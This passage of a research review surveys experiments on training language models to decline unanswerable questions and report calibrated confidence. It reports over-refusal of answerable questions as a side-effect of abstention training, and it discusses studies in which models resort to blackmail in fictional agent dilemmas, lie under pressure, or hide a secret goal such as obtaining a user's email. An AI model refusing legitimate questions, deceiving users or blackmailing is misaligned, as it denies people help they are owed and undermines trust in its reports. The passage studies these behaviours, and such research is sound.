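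*Masked by Consensus* (2026) objects that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. If two models usually get the same questions right and wrong, signals about one model's correctness can appear to predict the other's equally well. The paper therefore compared probes on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better than another model's activations did, for every model tested, but only in factual domains. This fits the small effect that Kadavath and colleagues found when they compared two models of similar ability.

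The two sides are measuring different things, since a small private signal can exist in a model's activations without affecting its yes-or-no replies. Labels from the model itself should therefore matter most to a developer when its knowledge differs from other models', for instance after further training on a company's internal documents. HonestyBench and the other public question sets in these experiments contain few such cases, so good transfer between them can come almost entirely from difficulty that models share.

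## Choosing the training data

Besides the labels that determine which questions a model should decline, a developer chooses which questions to collect, in what proportions, and what the example responses look like. Few experiments change one of these choices at a time and then test the model on other subjects. The most detailed evidence comes from a set of mathematics problems that several later projects have reused.

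### Unanswerable mathematics

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models less likely to decline to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before such training and 8% afterwards. To counter this, they built the Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset, using OpenAI's o3-mini to edit competition problems so that they no longer had an answer. For each problem, o3-mini applied the most suitable of five edits or made no change. The table applies the edits to an invented problem: "A train travels at 60 km/h for 2 hours. How far does it go?"

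| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | A train travels for 2 hours. How far does it go? |
| Make key information ambiguous | A train travels at 50 to 70 km/h for 2 hours. How far does it go? |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A train travels at 60 km/h for −2 hours. How far does it go? |
| Ask about an unrelated object | A train travels at 60 km/h for 2 hours. How far does the bus go? |
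| Delete the question | A train travels at 60 km/h for 2 hours. |

The real edits can be much harder to spot. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 and erases one of them, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. SUM's version omits the starting number, so the answer could also be 37 (from 18 numbers starting with 27) or 21 (from 35 numbers starting with 18). After ordinary training, a model answered 37, based on an unsupported assumption that there were 18 numbers. After training with SUM, it declined to answer because the problem didn't give enough information.

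Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples by hand, since judging them takes competition-level mathematics. They judged that 87% of o3-mini's edits had worked, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. The two researchers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the failed edits probably left the problem solvable, in which case the training rewarded the model for wrongly refusing to answer.

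Shi and colleagues trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of them with SUM versions. Models earned one point for correctly answering an intact problem or saying "I don't know" to an edited one, and nothing otherwise. The table compares training with no SUM problems to training with 10%. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

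| Model | Refusal: SUM test problems | Refusal: SelfAware | Accuracy: school mathematics (GSM8K) | Accuracy: AMC 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

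On three other mathematics tests, accuracy changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points. The AMC losses are larger but less certain, because that test has only 40 problems. The small mathematics model lost ten points on AMC even though it had barely learned to refuse, declining only 1% of SUM's own test problems. Because the training had not worked at this share, the model's 0.35 on SelfAware isn't a failure of transfer.

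For the three larger models, refusal clearly spread from mathematics to factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but their test can't establish that. They used only the 1,032 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and their answerable test questions were all mathematical, so they did not measure how often the models wrongly refused answerable factual questions. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 1.00, slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

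The prompt also made refusal easier. Shi and colleagues followed every question with an instruction that began "If you don't know the answer" and told the model to reply "I don't know". Such an instruction can make a large difference. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to abstain. The model's F1 score for abstention on AbstentionBench was 0.75 when the prompt explicitly invited abstention but 0.62 when it did not.

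Later experiments with SUM did measure wrong refusals. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 23,000 SUM problems and 57,000 answerable ones, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. When they tested it on AbstentionBench, over-abstention had transferred along with abstention. The SUM model had a higher F1 score for abstention than a model trained by their own method, but it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly (76.7% against 85.2%). The gap widened when the prompt explicitly invited abstention (68.1% against 84.0%).

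*Abstain-R1* had a milder result. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned from examples of abstention in several subjects before its reinforcement learning on SUM. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test absent from its training data, it declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, and 16.8% of answerable ones, up from 15.3%, a modest improvement in telling the two apart. On SelfAware, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. The starting model had not been through ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it already declined most of these questions. Shi and colleagues report much larger jumps, but they compare against models whose mathematics training had just weakened their tendency to refuse.

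### The share of unanswerable questions

When SUM made up 1% of the training data, all four models still answered most unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate, averaged over the three unanswerable test sets, was below 0.2 at 1% SUM, about 0.8 at 10%, and 0.95 at both 30% and 50%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate was still near 0.15 at 10% but reached 0.9 at 30%. No single share suits every model, possibly because reinforcement learning has few refusals to reward when a model rarely refuses.

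Raising the share of SUM from 0% to 50% lowered accuracy on answerable mathematics from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. Shi and colleagues kept the total number of training problems fixed, so a model trained with 50% SUM also saw half as many solvable problems. The lost accuracy may come partly from this reduced practice and partly from needless refusals.

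*Omni-Persona* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a different kind of task, personalization with text, images and sound, after reinforcement learning on the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. As the training mix went from no unanswerable items to about one for every answerable item, correct abstention rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, while recall on answerable items fell from 43.0% to 24.3%, which was 9.7 points below its level before training. The paper recommends a small but non-negligible share of unanswerable items. Its test items came from the same task, so the results can't show which share transfers best.

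The reward can matter as much as the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* kept unanswerable questions at about 30% of its reinforcement learning data and varied the penalty for refusing an answerable question.

| Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
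| About 30%, no penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| About 30%, penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| About 30%, penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The version without a penalty refused the most unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. SUM's original reward had no such penalty, so refusing a solvable problem earned nothing, the same as answering it wrongly. A developer who copies the 10% share from Shi and colleagues but uses a different reward may therefore get a very different refusal rate.

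### More reasons to abstain and more subjects

SUM contains five kinds of defect, but Shi and colleagues did not train on one kind and test on another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports such an experiment with two kinds of factual error. In the first, the model draws on something it knows about the subject, such as the city where a person worked when asked where they were born. In the second, the wrong answer is unrelated to what the model knows about the subject. The researchers paired 1,000 questions that led to one kind of error with refusals and left 1,000 correctly answered questions unchanged.

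A Llama model trained on unconnected errors declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had produced connected errors. When trained on connected errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of the same kind. The paper attributes this to the model's activations, which are similar across unconnected errors but differ from subject to subject when the model recalls related facts. If that is right, adding more connected errors to the training data won't be enough to make refusal transfer to new ones. These are also the errors users are least likely to notice, because the answers sound plausible.

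Developers of current models mix subjects and reasons for abstaining in their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes training on factual questions from many domains. The target is the answer when it is clear, and "I don't know" when it depends on an unspecified source or date, as with the calories in an unnamed brand's product or a current statistic. Such questions are ambiguous for everyone, so the reason for abstaining is different from a gap in one model's memory.

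The evidence that training on more subjects helps comes mainly from confidence training. Kadavath and colleagues' model transferred better to school mathematics after training on four tasks than after training on trivia alone.

Varying the setting can help even when the requests stay the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether Anthropic's models resort to misconduct such as blackmail when they act as agents in fictional dilemmas. Their existing reinforcement learning consisted mostly of plain chats containing harmful requests. They kept the users' messages but made the system prompts longer and more varied, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the requests. Behavior in the agent dilemmas improved slightly faster than with the original chats. No comparable experiment has tested whether such tools or more varied system prompts would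 help abstention.

### The model's own answers or outside answers

The labels in abstention training data can describe what the model being trained knows or what another model knows. Either model can also write the example responses. Cheng and colleagues found that labels based on another model's knowledge made refusals less accurate. The evidence on which model should write the responses is less direct.

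*Abstain-R1* compared reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, with training the model to imitate reasoning that the larger model DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the same questions. Imitation raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 68.1% to 78.4%, but wrong refusals rose from 20.4% to 24.1% and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.2% to 47.1%. The two versions also had different training objectives, so the source of the text may not be the cause of these differences.

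*Stick to What You Know* (2026) instead rewrites ordinary fine-tuning answers to match what the model already knows. One variant, Recall Rewrite, declined unanswerable questions more reliably, including those about nonexistent concepts and those with false premises. Of the variants, it also refused most often in tests of factual accuracy, so part of the gain may be general caution. Training on answers full of facts that are new to the model can make it less likely to admit ignorance. In *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning on such facts reduced two models' scores for admitting ignorance to zero.

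The cleanest comparison of training on a model's own answers and on outside answers comes from research on lying. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a method in which a model answers a question and is then asked whether it lied. Half of the first answers in the training data are wrong, and the model learns to confess to those. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 on the same 594 exam questions. For one version, the wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 had made itself. For the other, they were multiple-choice options that GPT-4.1 had never picked in ten attempts, rather than answers written by another model.

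Training on outside errors transferred further than training on the model's own errors. In one test, a system prompt instructed the model to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. The outside-error version confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. The gap was 5 points for the own-error version, which was no better than the untrained model. In another test, the model played a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. When asked, the outside-error version almost always admitted the goal, while the own-error version was much less reliable in admitting it.

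This transfer came with seriously reduced accuracy. After a free-form version of the outside-error training, GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers 48% of the time on factual questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 11% after own-error training and 9% for the untrained model. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute the damage to the first turn of the training conversations, which trained the model to state things it had no tendency to believe. They therefore consider the method suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

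It is unclear why outside errors transfer better. One possibility is that a model believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them teaches it nothing about lying. But training on the model's own errors led to nearly the same transfer whether it gave them 13% or 65% of the time. All of these results come from one model, mostly with a single training run per version.

Anthropic researchers found narrow transfer in a related experiment. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies that open models told under pressure in 12 settings, and trained Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On held-out kinds, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model.

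Combining several kinds of lie in the training data did not improve this. Transfer followed surface similarity. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves a pretended inability, but didn't help with factual lies. The labels were also noisy. Another model later checked them and changed about a quarter, and some of the supposed lies may have been confusion. Hopkins and colleagues used the models' own lies, as the weaker version of the GPT-4.1 training did, but did not run a matched comparison with outside lies.

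Both studies concern lying rather than ignorance. A lying model has a better answer than the one it gives, and a confession depends on detecting that mismatch, which is absent when the model lacks the answer. The result with outside errors is therefore a poor reason to replace a model's own mistakes in abstention training, where those mistakes identify the questions it should decline.

### Explaining why

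Most abstention data pair a question with a refusal that gives no reason. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether example responses work better when they give reasons, though again for ethical dilemmas rather than ignorance. They generated thousands of scenarios like those in their test, where an AI agent could reach its goal through misconduct, and kept responses that avoided misconduct. For a second dataset, they sampled new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about ethics and norms, then removed the instruction before training. The agent behaved well in both datasets but explained its reasons more often in the second.

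In a third dataset, which was less similar to the test, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 was the model in each case.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, good behavior with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
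| Advice to users, with reasons | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on cases like the test, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also did best in a broader automated audit of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test improved the test score without a matching improvement in other situations, which made the test less informative.

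The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The last row of the table shows that the advice data depended on Claude revising each response to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, which could improve the reasoning, the recommendation or both. The analogy between ethics and knowledge is also limited, because a model can apply a principle such as "don't deceive the people you work for" to a situation it has never seen, but it can't use a principle to work out whether it remembers the birthplace of a minor painter. Reasons should help more with unanswerable questions, where the model can find what is missing or contradictory by reading closely.

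*Abstain-R1* tests this directly for such questions. It gives the full reward for declining only if another model judges the explanation of what is missing to be correct. Removing the reward for explanations lowered refusals of unanswerable questions from 68.1% to 64.5%, but wrong refusals also fell, from 20.4% to 17.2%. The difference between the two rates stayed at about 47 points. Rewarding explanations made refusals more useful, raising the share of unanswerable questions that received a correct explanation from 50.2% to 55.1%, but it hardly improved decisions about when to refuse. The comparison used only the paper's main test, whose sources overlap with the training data.

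Li and colleagues took a less direct approach, with no refusals in the training data. Their model reads two attempted solutions to a mathematics problem, along with the correct answer, and learns to write a short analysis of which attempt is more trustworthy. After training on 70,352 such comparisons and ordinary mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model declined 51.8% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions without any prompt to abstain. The same model without the comparisons declined 45.2%, with about the same precision. But a control model trained on a similar number of ordinary solved problems instead of the comparisons declined 49.8%, so most of the improvement could come from more training on mathematics. At 4 billion parameters, the control model did better than the one trained on comparisons, declining 53.6% against 49.9%.

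### Tracing abstention to single examples

Instead of designing a new dataset, a developer can look for the examples in an existing one that already affect abstention. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for 64,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example *z*, the influence is

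I(*z*) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ).

θ is the model's weights, and f measures how likely the model is to give abstaining responses to 300 chosen questions. L is the training loss on *z*, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. The gradients ∇f and ∇L point in the directions in weight space that most increase f and L. Giving *z* more weight in training should increase abstention if its influence is positive and reduce it if negative.

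One example with positive influence is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the response declines because Alice is fictional. An example with negative influence is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them confidently.

Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data, and changed them in three ways:

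1. Delete them.
2. Double their weight in training.
3. Keep the questions but rewrite the responses, either as refusals or as willingness to answer.

After each change, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order. They made the same changes to random examples for comparison. Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects on four models, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting examples worked in both directions, and rewriting the selected examples had a stronger effect than rewriting random ones. The table shows the effect of rewriting the examples with the most negative influence as refusals. Recall and precision refer to abstention on a sample of AbstentionBench.

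| Model | Recall: original data | Recall: random examples rewritten | Recall: selected examples rewritten | Precision: original data | Precision: selected examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For Gemma3-4B, rewriting the examples with positive influence worked better, raising recall to 0.63. A ranking computed with the 1-billion-parameter model was also useful for the other three models, which would save a developer much of the computation.

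The rewritten data made models abstain more, but mostly didn't make their decisions more accurate. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for each model in the table. Nearly every additional correct refusal came with an additional wrong one. Judging from its figures, OLMo2-7B went from wrongly refusing about 11% of answerable questions to wrongly refusing about 24%.

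The improvement in recall was also limited to certain reasons for abstaining. The 300 questions used for the ranking mostly had unknown answers or false premises, and recall rose most on test questions of those two kinds. On questions with missing context, training on the selected examples often worked less well than training on random ones. Selecting data this way therefore tends to strengthen the kinds of abstention that the developer included in the ranking questions.

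### Evidence for each property

| Property | What changed and what stayed fixed | Effect on transfer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unanswerable questions | Shi and colleagues varied SUM from 0% to 50% with the total number of problems fixed | At 10%, refusal spread to factual questions in three of four models; higher shares tended to cost accuracy in mathematics | Good for more refusal, weak for better decisions, because the factual test had no answerable questions |
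| Variety of reasons for abstaining | *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* changed the kind of error paired with refusals, with 1,000 examples of each | Refusal reached 82% on the same kind of error and 28% on the other | Limited: evidence that one reason is too narrow, but no test of adding reasons one by one |
| Number of domains | Kadavath and colleagues compared one task with four; Hopkins and colleagues combined kinds of lie | More tasks improved confidence on new mathematics problems; more kinds of lie did not improve detection of new kinds | Mixed, and neither result concerns abstention |
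| Source of example answers | Chaurasia and colleagues changed whose errors the model confessed to, with the questions fixed | Outside errors transferred further but caused many more factual mistakes | Weak for abstention: one model, and the subject is lying |
| Reasons in the responses | Kutasov and colleagues changed the responses to similar dilemmas; *Abstain-R1* removed its reward for explanations | Reasons greatly reduced misconduct; explanations barely changed how well the model separated answerable from unanswerable questions | Good for ethical dilemmas, weak for abstention |
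| Responses to influential examples | Luo and colleagues deleted, reweighted or rewrote the same 1,600 examples, with the training order fixed | Only rewriting had a reliable effect, mainly on the targeted reasons for abstaining | Good for more refusal across four models, but wrong refusals rose too |

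## Checking new subject areas and new forms of confidence report

Most of the training questions described so far come from trivia, exams or mathematics. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained models on all three and tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. Their study, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also changed the form of the confidence report by asking a model to choose which of two questions it would get right instead of rating its confidence in one answer.

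### Turning agreement into a confidence target

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini (a small OpenAI model) and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The training datasets were MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions, mostly with ten options), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. They made the training examples in five steps.

1. Sample ten answers to each question and find the most common one.
2. Calculate the share of the ten that match it.
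3. Take all the questions in the dataset with the same share, and find how often their most common answer is correct. On MMLU-Pro, agreement of 8 in 10 might go with an accuracy of only 35%.
4. Use that accuracy as the target confidence, after adding a random number between −0.05 and 0.05.
5. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer, followed by the target confidence.

The model learns to repeat its own usual answer, right or wrong, so its accuracy hardly changes and a higher AUROC can't come from better answers.

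Step 3 corrects for models' tendency to repeat the same wrong answer. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped it and used the raw share as the target, ECE on new questions from the training datasets was 0.27 higher on average. On GSM8K it was 0.37 instead of 0.04. AUROC hardly changed, so the ranking comes from the agreement and the correction only sets the level of confidence. They didn't repeat this comparison in the new subject areas.

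The random number in step 4 made almost no difference to ECE or AUROC, but it increased the number of different confidence values GPT-4.1-mini used on TriviaQA from 12 to 81. This gives a developer more thresholds to choose from.

### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

The table gives results before and after training on all three datasets together. MetaMedQA is the set of medical questions with "don't know" among the options. LegalBench tests legal reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, here with one true and one false option per question. The accuracy figures are for GPT-4.1-mini before training.

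| Test set | Accuracy | GPT-4.1-mini AUROC | GPT-4.1-mini ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 21% | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 69% | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
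| LegalBench (new) | 58% | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 81% | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 |

Weighted by the number of questions, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 within the training domains and by 0.03 outside them. AUROC rose by 0.17 within them and by 0.05 outside. (The within-domain averages come from models trained on one dataset each, which did about as well as the model in the table.)

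The difference in ECE reductions exaggerates how much was lost in the new domains. Before training, both models mostly stated a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, so their ECE was largest where their accuracy was lowest. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten sampled answers agreed, to even out the spread of agreement levels. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answers from 54% to 31% on MMLU-Pro and from 84% to 56% on TriviaQA. They did not filter the new test sets this way, and ECE there started at an average of 0.22, so it could not have fallen by 0.57. The values after training are a fairer comparison. GPT-4.1-mini ended at 0.04 to 0.08 in the training domains and 0.18 to 0.20 in the new ones, a gap that is still substantial but much smaller than the difference in reductions suggests.

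Llama's calibration carried over better. Its ECE ended at 0.09 in medicine and 0.08 in law, about the same as on new trivia questions. However, MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law, so neither subject was entirely new to the models. Training on mathematics and trivia alone might have transferred less well.

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini got better at ranking its answers, but its calibration got worse. In the earlier worked example, too, the ranking held while the level of confidence was wrong. TruthfulQA was easy for the untrained model, and its usual confidence of 0.9 happened to be close to its accuracy of 81%. Training taught the model that its answers are right much less often than that. If nearly all of the calibration error after training was underconfidence, average confidence fell to about 0.60 while accuracy was 78%.

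The number of options probably also contributed. A random guess is right 10% of the time with ten options, as in most of MMLU-Pro, and 50% of the time with two, as in TruthfulQA. An equally unsure model should therefore report higher confidence on TruthfulQA, but nothing in the training data could have taught it to do so. Llama's ECE on TruthfulQA rose by a similar amount, from 0.08 to 0.18.

Training on a single dataset transferred less. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on one of the three datasets and tested it on the other two, AUROC rose by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.17 on the dataset used in training. ECE fell by 0.43, but accuracy was below 50% on all three datasets, so a model could achieve most of that reduction by lowering its confidence on every question. The worst case was training on trivia and testing on GSM8K, where ECE was still 0.38 and accuracy fell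 from 21% to 6%.

### Rating one answer and choosing between two

In the second task, the model sees two questions and says which it is more likely to answer correctly. It was trained to choose the question on which its ten sampled answers agreed more. If rating and comparing use the same internal confidence signal, training on either task should improve performance on the other.

The table shows results averaged over the three new subject areas. The comparison score is the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher agreement, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

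| Model | Training | Rating: AUROC | Rating: ECE | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| | Rating | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| | Comparing | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| | Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| | Rating | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| | Comparing | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| | Both | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Training on one task did not help with the other, in either direction or for either model. Training on the comparison task left ECE unchanged, as expected, because the model never practised writing a number. It also did not improve AUROC, which is more surprising because AUROC depends only on ranking, and the comparison task trains ranking. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one signal.

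The self-knowledge hypothesis would still fit if fine-tuning connected a shared internal signal only to the trained form of report. A developer with a rating-trained model is better off having it rate questions separately and comparing the numbers than asking it to choose between questions. On TruthfulQA, when rating-trained GPT-4.1-mini had one right and one wrong answer in a pair, it gave the right one higher confidence 73% of the time. When it had to choose between two questions directly, it picked the one it got right only 44% of the time, though the pairs were selected somewhat differently.

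Training on both tasks improved ratings in the new subject areas for both models. Compared with training on comparisons alone, it also made GPT-4.1-mini better at comparing but made Llama worse, with its score falling from 0.69 to 0.66. The ratings may have improved because training on both tasks provides more examples, rather than because the tasks are varied. A control trained on the same number of examples, all of them ratings, would distinguish between these explanations.

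Comparison scores in new subject areas also improved only after training on several subjects. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained on one dataset, its comparison score on the other two changed only slightly, by −0.03 to +0.02. When it was trained on all three, its score in new subject areas rose by 0.07.

### From numbers to words

Rewording a confidence rating is a smaller change than switching to a new task. Earlier work often didn't express confidence in words at all. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained probes and small adapter modules on a model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct. This beat methods that use only the model's text, but it requires access to the weights, and the user gets a score that is separate from the answer.

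Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to write the confidence themselves. After the model answers a question, the method reads the probability *qᵢ* that it would write each confidence from 0% to 100%. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

L = Σᵢ *qᵢ* × (*y* − *i*/100)².

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model would write a confidence of 90% with probability 0.8 and 30% with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.67. If the model always wrote 30%, the loss would be 0.09. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model always writes the available number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only one graded answer per question, and 2,000 questions from HotpotQA were enough.

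They tested three models on mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps. The table shows averages over these four sets, none of which was in the training data. In the last column, the models had to report their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", although their training had used only numbers.

| Model | ECE | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, words |
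|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.57 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

The model kept most of its improvement in ranking when it reported confidence in words instead of numbers. However, the test was fairly easy because the prompt defined "high" as 66–100%, "medium" as 33–66% and "low" as 0–33%, so the model could pick a number as it had learned to and then convert it to a word.

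In a harder test, Llama was prompted to express its uncertainty in any form, with phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", and GPT-4o converted the wording into a percentage. On the four unseen sets, training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67 but lowered ECE only from 0.17 to 0.14, and on StrategyQA ECE got worse. The improvement in ranking therefore carried over to free wording more clearly than the improvement in calibration.

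ConfTuner also improved calibration on TruthfulQA, where Steyvers and colleagues' training had harmed it. Llama's ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.20, while its AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. Calibration probably improved because the test was about as hard for Llama as HotpotQA. In this version, the models wrote their own answers and Llama got 37% right, compared with 36% on HotpotQA, so the level of confidence it learned in training was roughly appropriate. Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of GSM8K correctly, far above its 29% on HotpotQA, and its ECE on GSM8K stayed at 0.13. Whether calibration transfers therefore seems to depend as much on how accuracy changes as on the subject, as it did with RLCR.

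The training subject affected the ranking too. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on TriviaQA still fell from 0.19 to 0.10, but its AUROC stayed at 0.60, compared with 0.68 after training on HotpotQA.

Another experiment in ConfTuner suggests a partial explanation for the failure to transfer between rating and comparing. When the trained Llama model had to state its confidence before answering, its average AUROC on the unseen sets fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and its ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.20. In Steyvers and colleagues' comparison task, the model also chose a question before writing either answer, whereas it gave its ratings after answering. The two tasks therefore differed in the information available to the model as well as in form. The loss of performance in ConfTuner was only partial, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole failure.

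A developer who knows which form of confidence report users will see can train the model directly on that form. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* did this with RLCR on mathematics, using a separate training run for each form. On general questions, the model that reported low, medium or high confidence was less miscalibrated than the model that reported two-decimal probabilities (ECE of 0.24 versus 0.33), but it ranked its answers less well (AUROC of 0.64 versus 0.69).

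### Newer tests in science and medicine

Most experiments from 2026 show that calibration training helps in a new subject, but their results differ on how well confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* trained models on mathematics to state a confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on graduate-level science and trivia. These models were better calibrated than models trained with competing methods, although confidence from some of the competing models separated right from wrong answers slightly better. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence model trained on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions and still separated right from wrong answers competitively. EliCal's lead on MMLU, which covers many subjects, is further evidence that confidence from outside the model's text can transfer.

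Two other results are less favorable. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) trained small confidence modules on TriviaQA or on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. One training method, "oracle training", lost its advantage over the others on the biomedical questions, so a developer who chose a method based on trivia results could choose wrongly for medicine. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on activations and tested them across factual recall, logic and mathematics. The effect on calibration varied with the model and the amount of training data, with no stable trend, though the probes transferred between datasets that need similar reasoning.

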